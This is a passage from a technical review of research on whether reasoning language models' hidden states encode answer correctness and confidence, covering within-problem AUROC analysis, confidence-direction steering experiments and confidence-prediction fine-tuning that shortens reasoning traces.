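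Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models contain information about whether their answers are right but use it poorly, because the models kept thinking when the probe was already confident. Stopping them at that point saved up to 24% of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy.

A probe can predict whether an answer will be correct when the model has barely begun to work it out. This is surprising, but less so if the probe detects problems that the model usually solves, because that information is available from the start.

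### Two comparisons in one number

In an AUROC, each pair of a right and a wrong attempt earns a credit of 1 for the correct order and 0.5 for a tie. When a test contains many problems, the two attempts in a pair may come from the same problem or from different ones. If $\lambda$ is the share of same-problem pairs, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\, W + (1-\lambda)\, B$$

where $W$ is the average credit on same-problem pairs and $B$ is the average credit on pairs that mix two problems. A score that depends only on the problem gives the same value to every attempt at it. All same-problem pairs then tie, and $W$ is exactly 0.5, but $B$ can still be close to 1.

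*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions, each attempted ten times. The model answers the easy question correctly nine times and the hard one once. The score is 1 for every attempt at the easy question and 0 for every attempt at the hard one.

| Right attempt at | Wrong attempt at | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
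| Easy question | Easy question | 9 × 1 = 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 1 × 9 = 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Easy question | Hard question | 9 × 9 = 81 | 1 | 81 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 0 |

The credits add up to 90 out of 100, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each question, the AUROC is 0.50 because the score doesn't separate right attempts from wrong ones.

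In this example, $\lambda$ is 0.18, but it shrinks as the number of problems grows. If every problem contributes the same number of answers, $\lambda$ is at most one divided by the number of problems. Zhang and colleagues tested the Llama model on 491 MATH problems, which would make this limit about 0.2%. Perfectly separating right from wrong answers within each trace, instead of guessing, would then raise the probe's score by only 0.001. The real share depends on how the answers are spread over the traces, but it must be small. The 0.84 on MATH therefore comes almost entirely from comparing answers to different problems. This doesn't show that the probe reads only difficulty, but the score would be much the same if it did.

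### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, measured how well a predictor can do without reading the trace at all. For attempt $j$ at a problem with $k$ attempts, the predictor is the share of the other attempts that were right:

$$\hat{d}_j = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i \neq j} y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. On 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 mathematics problems, this score reached an AUROC of 0.873, although for 92% of the problems it rested on a single other attempt. On GPQA, with 256 attempts per question by the ordinary model Llama-3.3-70B, it reached 0.917. Both numbers are inside the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut gives for published probes.

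This predictor wouldn't work on a new problem because it needs the answer key to grade the other attempts. It is a reference for how high an AUROC can get from difficulty alone. Two methods can reach the same AUROC using different information, so the result doesn't show what information the published probes use.

Some probes use hidden states taken after the model reads the question but before it writes anything, so they can only be reading the problem. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained such probes to predict whether the model's answer would be right. The probes generalized poorly to questions that need mathematical reasoning. Their scores correlated strongly with "I don't know" replies, which suggests that the scores are related to the model's confidence.

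*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares question-only probes with two baselines that use only the prompt's wording. One counts the words, and the other, TF-IDF, weights each word by how distinctive it is. According to Bulut, the probes beat baselines of this kind, and the probes' signal declines as models get larger thinking budgets. This decline would make sense if the outcome of a longer attempt depended more on how the attempt goes.

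### Taking an early signal apart

Bulut also rebuilt a published probe by Joey David, who had reported an AUROC of 0.84 from the first tokens of a trace. Bulut used a public dataset in which the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 attempted each of 128 MATH problems 256 times. Only 22 problems had enough right and wrong attempts to compare within a problem, which left 5,632 attempts. The table shows how the probe performed at five points in the trace.

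| Tokens written | AUROC, all problems pooled | AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The pooled score after four tokens matches the published one, but within problems the probe does no better than guessing. The 95% interval for the within-problem score is 0.466 to 0.527, so even a small average effect is unlikely. The pooled score also falls quickly as the model writes. Bulut attributes this to traces of the prompt that remain in the hidden states just after it and then fade.

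A probe trained on pooled data may never learn to detect differences between attempts at the same problem. So Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained the probe again. It did no better at four tokens, reached 0.556 at 32 tokens and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 afterwards. Separate probes for each problem found a clear early signal in 3 of the 22 problems. In two of these, the wrong attempts were four to six times shorter than the right ones, so the model apparently did hardly any reasoning before answering wrongly. But the three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 wrong attempts, and there was no such signal in the problems that the model usually failed.

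In a separate experiment, Bulut wrote down the analysis before seeing the test results. The baseline predicted success from the problem's difficulty level, its topic, simple counts of its text and which of two small models solved it. Adding 15 measures of the first 512 tokens, such as entropy and changes in the hidden states, raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The test contained only 33 traces, and the interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the experiment could have missed a moderately useful signal.

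Bulut also probed only small models, and read their hidden states from compressed 4-bit versions. The within-problem result covers only mathematics and the first 512 tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues read hidden states at points where the model had already reached an answer. Bulut accepts that the result may differ at those points. He predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-problem comparison would substantially reduce Zhang and colleagues' numbers, but did not test this.

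One of Zhang and colleagues' results suggests that some signal would remain after controlling for difficulty. Their probe's accuracy rose by about 5 points over the last twentieth of each chunk. The problem doesn't get easier in those few lines, so the probe is probably detecting something about the answer itself.

### Breakthroughs and fresh starts

The same paper questions a common way of finding turning points in a trace, which is to cut it at many places and have the model continue from each. If most continuations succeed from some point onwards, the model may have just had an insight there, but success rates also rise when the remaining work becomes short enough to fit the token limit.

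Bulut's control is to compare each continuation with a fresh attempt that has the same total number of tokens. If $\hat{p}(t)$ is the share of continuations from token $t$ that succeed within 1,024 more reasoning tokens, and $\hat{R}(n)$ is the share of fresh attempts that succeed within $n$ tokens, the value of the text so far is

$$\text{advantage}(t) = \hat{p}(t) - \hat{R}(t + 1024)$$

Suppose three of four continuations from token 3,072 succeed. If three of four fresh attempts of 4,096 tokens also succeed, the advantage is 0, meaning the earlier text did not raise the success rate. If all the fresh attempts fail, the advantage is 0.75.

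Bulut ran this test on 89 MATH problems with two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 3B. A point counted as a genuine breakthrough if it had a continuation success rate of at least 75% and an advantage of at least 0.5, on a problem that fresh attempts of 4,096 tokens did not solve as reliably. Only 1 of the 178 model-problem pairs had such a point. Ministral's success depended heavily on the token limit. On problems that it didn't solve almost at once, fresh attempts solved 0% with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192. Gemma stayed at 10 to 12% whatever the limit.

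This definition is demanding, and partial traces still helped. In all nine cases that allowed an exact comparison, continuing from a partial trace beat starting again, by a median of 0.31. Earlier thinking therefore mostly reduced the further thinking needed to reach a solution. A "wait" that seems to turn a failing attempt into a successful one may also just mark the point where the rest of the solution became short enough to finish.

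### Two answers to the same question

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, added difficulty to the baseline and compared answers to the same question. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, is a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. It runs each token through the same 48 layers four times, so it has more hidden states to read than an ordinary network. The model answered each synthetic logic question four times, and the probe read only the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion.

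On one set of 599 questions, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and added six facts about each one to the baseline, including the prompt length and the number of reasoning steps in the proof. On these questions, the baseline reached 0.681 and the hidden states alone reached 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with an interval from −0.006 to +0.109. Much of what the probe predicted could therefore also be predicted from the question.

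But in 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe still scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64 to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Difficulty can't explain this result, because it is the same for both answers in a pair.

The probe may have been detecting how early an answer came. In 78% of the 237 such pairs on these questions, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs and in 52% of the others. Wrong answers coming earlier is the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics, where wrong attempts tend to be longer. So among answers to the same problem, a sign of a wrong answer on one kind of task may be a sign of a right answer on another.

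A simple word-based classifier that read the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe within questions, at 75%, so on this task the hidden states offered no advantage over the visible text. The probe was also not clearly better than chance on GSM8K problems, where it chose correctly in 53% of pairs, or in an earlier version of the model, where it chose correctly in 57%.

### Signals near the end of the trace

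Zhou and colleagues tested a different signal, token certainty, in five reasoning models on AIME and GPQA. Token certainty measures how far the most likely next token is ahead of the alternatives. Averaged over whole responses, one version of this score had an AUROC of 0.799 when they pooled all answers, but 0.583 when they compared answers to the same question. Pairs of answers to different questions made up 99.05% of the pooled pairs, so the same-question result barely affects the pooled AUROC.

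Certainty over the opening tokens helped tell easy questions from hard ones, but was close to chance within questions. The within-question signal was stronger towards the end, and reached 0.633 when the researchers scored only the final answer's tokens. This fits Bulut's null result for the opening of the trace, but is a reason not to extend that result to the places where Zhang and colleagues read their probes.

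Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, probed hidden states for correctness after the thinking, just before the answer. They trained the probe on trivia questions and tested it on four sets of factual questions, with ten attempts at each question. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's AUROC on the trivia set was 0.948 over all answers and 0.743 when comparing only attempts at the same question. On the hardest set, SimpleQA, the corresponding figures were 0.705 and 0.561.

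| Study | Signal | Where it is read | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut | Probe | First 4 tokens | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| Kirin, harder logic questions | Probe | First 48 tokens | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Token certainty | Whole response | 0.799 | 0.583 |
| Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | Probe | After the thinking | 0.705–0.948 | 0.650 |

These studies differ in models, tasks and weighting, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Hidden states still seem to carry information about the particular attempt, but except on Kirin's logic questions, it is much weaker than the pooled numbers suggest.

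Xi and colleagues found that counting how often each answer came up among the ten attempts worked about as well within questions as the probe (0.637 against 0.650). The probe needs only one attempt instead of ten, but when they used it to pick the best of several answers, it did about as well as a majority vote.

### Doubt about the problem and doubt about the answer

A probe that reads only the problem can still be picking up uncertainty, because "difficulty" in these studies mostly means how often this particular model succeeds, which is close to how unsure it should be about the question as a whole. Xi and colleagues used such information to train Qwen3-14B to state the probe's probabilities as its own confidence, and its ECE on unfamiliar question sets fell from 0.542 to 0.113.

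Such a probe is unsuitable for testing whether a model thinks longer on attempts where it is less sure. It gives nearly the same value to every attempt at a problem, so its values would not vary with trace length across those attempts even if the model's uncertainty did.

The distinction also weakens the claim that models make poor use of information about correctness. If the probe mostly detects that a problem is easy, the model could contain that information without encoding which of its intermediate answers is right. It would then have no information about its current answer's correctness to use. Early stopping could still save tokens, because the first answer to an easy problem is usually right. Zhang and colleagues compared their probe with a rule that stops after a fixed number of answers, but not with a rule that uses only the question. The second comparison would show whether the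 model encodes the correctness of its current answer.

### A checklist for a claimed correctness signal

1. How many attempts did the model make at each problem? With one final answer per problem, the AUROC compares only different problems. With several answers per trace, it still compares mostly different problems.
2. What is the AUROC within problems, and how many problems does it rest on? Problems that the model always or never solves drop out. Xi and colleagues started with 1,000 questions per dataset and had between 158 and 361 left for Qwen3-14B. The interval should come from resampling whole problems, because attempts at the same problem are not independent.
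3. Does the signal beat a question-only baseline? A human difficulty rating is a weak one. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt is stronger and needs no extra attempts.
4. Does it beat signals that anyone can read from the output, such as trace length, agreement between attempts, or a classifier that reads the same text?
5. Had the model already answered? Kirin's earlier tests cut each trace just before the line marked as the final answer, but 56% of the traces had already stated the right conclusion by then. A probe in that position may be checking an answer instead of predicting one.
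6. What counts as wrong? With a limit of 224 tokens, 61% of Ouro-RLTT's answers to a set of GSM8K problems counted as right. With 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that could be scored were right. Many of the "errors" were unfinished solutions, and a probe could predict those by recognizing long problems.
7. Do the probabilities hold up on a dataset that the probe was not trained on? Xi and colleagues' trivia probe ranked answers to MATH problems well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its ECE there was 0.398.
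8. Does changing the signal change what the model does? Kirin tried seven ways of pushing hidden states in a direction linked to success, and none consistently made the model succeed more often. The trials were small, and they don't rule out that a different push would work.

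## Changing a model's confidence and watching its thinking

A signal in a model's hidden states can predict how long the model will think without influencing that length, because something else, such as the miscopied sign in the rectangle example, can affect both the signal and the length. Comparing attempts at the same problem doesn't fully rule this out, because the attempts differ in many ways besides the model's confidence.

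Researchers can get better evidence by intervening. They stop a trace at some token, then let the model continue from there with and without a change inside the network. Both continuations have the same problem and earlier text, so these can't explain a difference in length. However, the change may directly affect how likely the model is to write "wait" instead of affecting its confidence. It may also be much larger than anything that happens in ordinary use.

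### Building a direction for confidence

Cheng and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on three 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, Qwen3, and a distilled version of R1. As described earlier, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each answer proposal. They then split the proposals at the median rating, took 100 from each half, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the confidence question. The difference between the two averages is the confidence direction:

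$$v = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{high}} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{100}\sum_{q\,\in\,\text{low}} h(q)$$

If hidden states had only two numbers, the high-confidence average might be (3, 1) and the low-confidence average (1, 1). The direction would then be the difference between them, (2, 0).

Adding such a direction to the hidden states while a model writes is called steering:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, n\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

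Here $n$ is the average length of the hidden states at that point in the network. With $\alpha = 1$, the push is as long as a typical hidden state, which is a large disturbance. A negative $\alpha$ pushes towards low confidence.

The direction depended little on how the researchers built it. Directions from the five benchmarks were nearly parallel (a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means the same direction). The proposals ranked in nearly the same order when the researchers asked for a number from 1 to 100, or for "low", "medium" or "high".

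### One push after an answer proposal

In the first test, Cheng and colleagues steered only at the last token of an answer proposal and measured the probability that the next word would be a hesitation word. They used 500 proposals, about half final and half mid-trace. For comparison, they built a stopping direction by subtracting the average hidden state at mid-trace proposals from the average at final ones. They also applied both directions at the end of the confidence question and measured how the rating changed.

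| Model and direction | Hesitation word, push up | Hesitation word, push down | Reported confidence, push up | Reported confidence, push down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, confidence | −22 points | +36 points | +1.2 | −3.5 |
| Olmo 3, stopping | −30 points | +26 points | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3, confidence | −22 points | +42 points | +1.0 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3, stopping | −24 points | +40 points | +0.6 | −0.6 |
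| R1-Distill, confidence | −34 points | +40 points | +0.9 | −5.2 |
| R1-Distill, stopping | −38 points | +43 points | +0.3 | −0.3 |

The researchers built the confidence direction from answers to a question that never appears in an ordinary trace, yet it changed hesitation about as much as the stopping direction did. The stopping direction, however, barely changed reported confidence. The upward pushes understate this difference because a rating of 8 can rise by only one point. When the initial rating was low, the confidence direction usually raised it by more than 2 points, and the stopping direction usually raised it by less than 1.

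The two directions are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. Cheng and colleagues also checked which words each direction would favour if the network converted it straight into output. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction favours words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. The stopping direction favours the start of the end-of-thinking marker at one end and "However" and "But" at the other. In the other two models, the high end of the stopping direction was hard to interpret.

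This suggests that the stopping direction acts on the choice of the next word, while the confidence direction acts on something that influences that choice. Two controls support this. A direction built from proposals with a high or low probability of a hesitation word changed hesitation more than the stopping or confidence direction did, but it barely changed reported confidence, so the confidence direction is not just a predictor of "wait". Confident proposals also tend to come later in a trace, but a confidence direction rebuilt from groups matched by position kept 89% of the effect on hesitation.

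It is less clear that the direction represents the model's estimate of being right. Cheng and colleagues derived it from reported confidence, and Kumaran found that reported confidence predicts whether a model commits to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. If the direction represents readiness to commit, it is unsurprising that pushing along it makes the model stop thinking.

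### Steering the rest of the trace

Cheng and colleagues next steered at every token after a proposal and let the model finish. They tried several steering strengths and reported the best one in each direction for each model. The table compares the steered continuations with unsteered ones from the same point. Token counts are for mid-trace proposals, and accuracy changes are in percentage points for all 500 proposals.

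| Model | Strength | Tokens | Accuracy | Strength | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | +0.75 | −1,906 | −0.6 | −0.25 | +3,472 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 | +0.25 | −618 | −0.6 | −0.25 | +2,183 | −0.7 |
| R1-Distill | +0.5 | −1,446 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +1,877 | −1.2 |

On average, pushing the model towards confidence shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens and led to about four fewer further answer proposals, while pushing it away from confidence added 2,511 tokens and about five proposals. After final proposals, the effects were much smaller (−107 and +370 tokens), since the model was about to stop anyway.

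Accuracy changed little partly because the researchers looked for strengths that left it nearly unchanged. At a stronger push of −0.5, Qwen3 wrote about 19,600 more tokens after mid-trace proposals and lost 41 points of accuracy overall. At +0.75, its traces became longer instead of shorter and its accuracy fell by 14 points. A push towards confidence therefore shortens traces only within a limited range of strengths, which differs between models.

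Making the models less confident led them to write more but did not reliably improve accuracy. At the earlier penalty of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ per token, accuracy would have to rise by 5 points to justify 2,511 extra tokens, and the largest gain was 0.2 points.

The effects on accuracy nearly cancel because a push towards confidence makes the models less likely to correct wrong proposals but also less likely to lose right answers, and a push away does the opposite. Cheng and colleagues took wrong proposals on problems where the model had also reached the right answer, in the same trace or another. Over the three models, 16% of unsteered continuations from these proposals ended with the right answer, compared with 13% after a push towards confidence and 18% after a push away. They also took right proposals on problems where the model had sometimes finished with a wrong answer. There, 9% of unsteered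 continuations lost the right answer, compared with 7% after a push towards confidence and 11% after a push away.

These differences are a few percentage points on 650 to 750 continuations per condition, and continuations of the same proposal are not independent. But we would expect them if the push made the model hold on to its current answer, right or wrong. Extra doubt helps only when the answer is wrong, and these pushes were applied whether or not it was.

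### Steering from the first token

A model in ordinary use doesn't mark its answer proposals, so the researchers also applied a weak push ($\alpha = 0.1$) throughout the trace. In a variant, they started the push only after the model had written 5,000 tokens. The table shows changes averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Length, from the start | Accuracy, from the start | Length, after 5,000 tokens | Accuracy, after 5,000 tokens |
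|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | −15.2% | −2.3 points | −7.1% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen3 | −8.4% | −0.4 points | −3.0% | +0.4 points |
| R1-Distill | −20.0% | −1.2 points | −10.4% | −0.7 points |

Steering from the start shortened traces in all three models. Only Olmo 3 had a loss of accuracy that sampling noise is unlikely to explain (interval −4.3 to −0.5 points). On the 2026 AIME, its accuracy fell 5 points, from 80.8% to 75.8%, while it used about 1,460 fewer tokens. Under the same token penalty, that saving is worth only 2.9 points.

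Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence is harmful because the first steps shape everything after them, so a model that is too sure at a pivotal step won't go back to it. Delaying the steering until 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy, which fits this explanation. But the delay also left many short traces unsteered, because they ended before that point.

Steering also changed the wording. The researchers had the models rewrite some answer proposals under a stronger push. On one problem, Olmo 3 had correctly proposed 107, then written that an olympiad problem might have a smaller answer. Under the push towards confidence, it wrote that it had consistently arrived at 107, then ended its thinking. On a school problem about the cost of a lunch, the distilled model had found the right total of $155. Under a push towards doubt, it reread the problem and started again with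 "Wait, hold on". When a push covers many tokens, some of its effect may therefore come from the text it produces, because the model's confident or doubtful sentences become part of its input as it continues.

### Confident words and confident states

To separate the two routes, Cheng and colleagues changed the text directly. They took mid-trace proposals that the model had followed with a hesitation word, and either replaced each one with a confident sentence, such as "Therefore, my final answer is 47", or added the confident sentence after it. As a control, they used a neutral sentence, "So the answer is 47". They then counted how often the model ended its thinking within 128 tokens. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

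| Model | Unchanged | Proposal replaced by a confident one | Neutral sentence added | Confident sentence added | Steering at one token ($\alpha = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 3.5% | +3.0 | +6.2 | +15.9 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3 | 6.8% | +6.6 | +18.2 | +27.3 | +15.6 |
| R1-Distill | 11% | +15.2 | +23.8 | +44.2 | +26.2 |

Adding a confident sentence made the models stop more often than steering did. A neutral sentence that only repeated the answer had more than half the effect in two of the three models, so much of the effect came from the repetition. Models often propose an answer twice in a row just before they finish, so a second proposal may itself be a cue to stop.

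Steering reduced the probability that the next word was a hesitation word by 48 to 71 points, while adding a confident sentence reduced it by only 3 to 31. After the added sentence, Olmo 3 still hesitated nearly every time, but it more often ended its thinking soon afterwards. Some hesitation at the end of a trace apparently doesn't reflect real uncertainty.

The researchers also tried the reverse, either replacing final proposals with doubtful sentences such as "Perhaps the answer is 47" or adding such sentences after them. Steering at full strength was more reliable than either change to the text at keeping the models thinking. Adding a doubtful sentence worked for Olmo 3 but had little effect on the other two models.

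### What the models do without a push

In steering, researchers move a hidden state along the confidence direction. To find out whether the models' own variation along it matters, Cheng and colleagues measured where each unsteered state lay along the direction when a model proposed an answer, and compared this with what the model did next. The table gives rank correlations for the 500 proposals. The highest possible correlation with stopping is 0.87, because stopping is a yes-or-no outcome.

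| Comparison | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position along the direction, and stopping | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Reported confidence, and stopping | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Position along the direction, and probability of a hesitation word | −0.68 | −0.60 | −0.46 |

For Olmo 3 and Qwen3, the hidden state's position along the direction predicted stopping better than the model's reported confidence did. The gap was largest in traces that ended with a wrong answer, where reported confidence had almost no relationship to stopping (0.09 and −0.03) but position along the direction was still related to it (0.36 and 0.58). These models may therefore stop on wrong answers because of something like confidence that their ratings don't reflect.

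These correlations pool different problems, though, and hard problems tend to contribute more mid-trace proposals, so difficulty could explain part of the correlations. The high-confidence proposals used to define the direction also came later in their traces, by about a quarter of the sequence of proposals. Comparing proposals at the same position in several attempts at one problem would remove both effects.

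In the distilled model, the position along the direction predicted hesitation words but had no relationship to stopping. Both can be true because a model can keep thinking without writing a hesitation word. On school mathematics, only 40% of the distilled model's mid-trace proposals led straight into one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which Olmo 3 and Qwen3 went through but the distilled model did not, may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one distilled model, for which they also used a direction from a different benchmark.

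The distilled model most clearly shows the limits of steering as evidence. Pushing it along the confidence direction shortened its traces by 20%, the largest reduction of the three models, even though its natural position along that direction had no relationship to when it stopped. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the direction can control backtracking, but that this doesn't guarantee models normally use it to the same extent.

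One way to test whether a model normally uses the direction would be to hold the hidden state at its average position along it, so that this position no longer varies between proposals. If the model relies on this variation to decide when to stop, it should then stop about equally often after firm and shaky proposals.

Some unsteered traces also end with the model writing that it has spent a lot of time on the problem and will go with its current answer, without claiming to be sure. Cheng and colleagues conclude that high confidence may be enough for a model to commit to an answer but isn't necessary. This also fits the stopping rule in the first section, under which a model that is unsure of its answer should stop if more thinking is unlikely to help.

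### Features that come before "wait"

Other researchers have started from the word "wait" and worked backwards. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied the 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 model and the base model it came from. They trained a "crosscoder", a network that describes the hidden states of both models as combinations of a shared set of 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature $j$, they then estimated how much it contributed to the probability of "wait" at the token just before the word:

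$$m_j = P(\text{wait}) - P(\text{wait} \mid \text{feature } j \text{ set to } 0)$$

If the probability of "wait" is 0.30 with the feature and 0.24 without it, the feature contributes 0.06. The researchers selected the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

Many of the features that promote "wait", and many of those that suppress it, exist in both the base and reasoning models. This fits the point in Hu and colleagues' survey that the internal patterns behind backtracking predate reasoning training. None of the promoting features were found only in the base model, while some of the suppressing features were found only in the reasoning model. Troitskii and colleagues warn that this classification is imprecise.

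They then steered with each of the 100 features on one problem, which asked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Features that promote "wait" often produced strings of "wait wait wait" when turned up and removed the word when turned down. The other group had more varied effects. One feature made the model go back to its original approach, another made it conclude, and a third made it write "I don't know" repeatedly.

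The last of these shows only that a feature can make the model sound uncertain. To find out whether the model also became less sure, researchers would have to force an answer partway through the steered text and check its probability.

Troitskii and colleagues also steered with four features during the first 100 tokens of each trace, on 100 MATH problems. Three of the four normally suppress "wait", yet all four made the traces longer, by a median of 21 to 45%. Accuracy stayed within 3 points of the original 81% for the three suppressing features and fell to 61% for the one that promotes "wait". They did not compare these features with random ones at the same strength, so the traces may have grown longer because the model was disturbed, whichever feature was used.

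The 2025 work on steering vectors from the first section, which treated backtracking and expressed uncertainty as separate behaviours, also starts from what the model writes. It builds a vector for each behaviour and uses it to make that behaviour more or less frequent. Cheng and colleagues note that the evaluation measures how well each vector controls the behaviour it came from. The stopping direction in their own experiment is a vector of this kind, and it changed hesitation without changing reported confidence. Being able to increase or reduce backtracking is therefore weak evidence that doubt is involved. The confidence direction is stronger evidence because it comes from one behaviour and changes another.

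### Training a model to predict its own confidence

Steering changes a model only while researchers are adding the vector. Hosseini and colleagues changed the model itself, by training it to predict how confident it is and then measuring how long it thinks. Their method, ConfSFT, works as follows:

1. The model writes eight attempts at each of about 87 competition problems.
2. At up to 32 occurrences of "Wait" in each trace, the researchers cut the trace, force an answer and compute its answer confidence from the token probabilities, as in the earlier section on measurement.
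3. They round the confidence up to the next multiple of 2%, so that 0.713 becomes "72%".
4. They add a sentence to the cut trace that begins to state the model's confidence in the answer so far, and train the model to complete it with "72%".
5. They repeat the process with the updated model and new problems.

The training adjusts the model only according to how well it predicts the percentage. It doesn't reward the model for stopping or for a short trace, and it doesn't use the correct answers. Afterwards, the model answers questions as usual, without writing confidence numbers in its traces.

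The researchers tested the trained models on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The table shows the averages.

| Model | Change in tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | −11.1% | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −10.3% | 60.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | −19.2% | 69.4% | 69.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −11.1% | 71.4% | 70.8% |

The traces became shorter in every model, even on science and programming questions, although all the training problems were mathematical. Average accuracy hardly changed, but on one set of programming problems it fell by 1.9 points for Qwen3 and 2.9 points for GPT-OSS, and neither interval includes zero. The token limit may have helped the trained models elsewhere, because a shorter trace is more likely to finish before the limit.

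### Is it the confidence that matters?

Any further training could change how much a model writes, so Hosseini and colleagues repeated the procedure with other labels. In the most important control, they shuffled the confidence percentages among the training examples so that they no longer matched the traces. They also tried labels showing the position of the cut in the trace, and labels of 100% for a correct forced answer and 2% for a wrong one. The table shows the change in tokens on the 2024 AIME.

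| Training label | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron-Nano-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | −11.7% | −9.7% |
| Shuffled confidence | −0.1% | +4.0% |
| Position in the trace | −7.3% | +1.3% |
| Whether the forced answer was correct | +5.9% | −2.9% |

Shuffling removed the effect, so the match between each trace and its confidence matters. The Gemma comparison is more reliable because all its variants had the same number of training rounds. For Nemotron, the researchers report the shuffled version after two rounds but ConfSFT after four, and ConfSFT's savings grow with more rounds. They also used the 2024 AIME to choose when to stop the main training runs, which could slightly favour ConfSFT.

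Training on position labels gave Gemma more than half of the saving it got from ConfSFT, so some of ConfSFT's effect on Gemma may come from the model learning how far along it is. The poor result with correctness labels is more surprising. If traces became shorter because the model learned to recognize when its answer was right, these labels should have worked at least as well as ConfSFT. They may work poorly because they are all-or-nothing, whereas a model's confidence usually changes gradually as it works. The model's own confidence may also be easier for it to learn, since its hidden states must already contain much of the information needed to produce the answer's probabilities.

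Hosseini and colleagues checked that Nemotron learned the task it was trained on. Over the training rounds, its predictions moved closer to its actual answer confidence. Before training, it predicted only a few different percentages, and afterwards it used a much wider range. Its traces also became shorter over the same rounds, but this doesn't show that better predictions caused the shortening.

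The researchers trained a classifier to sort the sentences in reasoning traces into eight types, including exploring, carrying out a plan and verifying, and found that ConfSFT barely changed the share of each. They present this as an advantage over methods that selectively cut certain kinds of reasoning. But if the model had learned to stop checking once it was sure, the share of verification should have fallen, so the result looks more like a general shortening. A more direct test would be to count the tokens the trained model writes after its answer confidence first reaches 0.95. Before training, the median for Nemotron was 1,766.

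### Rewarding short traces and matching length to difficulty

The usual way to shorten traces is to reward shortness. A reinforcement learning reward with a per-token penalty makes $\lambda$ positive in the first section's stopping rule, so training favors skipping checks that rarely help. The model could learn to do this by using its own uncertainty, or it could learn to write less about everything.

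Hosseini and colleagues compared ConfSFT with two methods that train directly for shorter traces. Adding a length penalty to the reward cut tokens by 5.5% on Nemotron and 1.8% on Gemma, less than ConfSFT did, although it used about 10,000 training problems. The penalty was sensitive to its settings, so other settings could do better. Fine-tuning on the model's own short, correct traces cut tokens by 17.2% on Qwen3, close to ConfSFT's 19.2%, and by 11.0% on Nemotron, but it saved none on Gemma. It also changed the mix of sentence types much more than ConfSFT did.

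Other methods try to match the length of a trace to the difficulty of the problem. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) score each training problem by how long an answer another model, DeepSeek-V3, writes for it, with a small addition if that answer is wrong. They limit the score $d$ to between 0.2 and 1.8 and subtract a penalty from the reward for an attempt of $T$ tokens:

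$$\text{penalty} = \min\left(0.5,\; \frac{T}{9000}\right)(d + 0.8)$$

For 1,800 tokens, the penalty is 0.20 on the easiest problems and 0.52 on the hardest, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. As published, the formula penalizes length more on harder problems, but it would need to penalize length less on them to encourage longer thinking.

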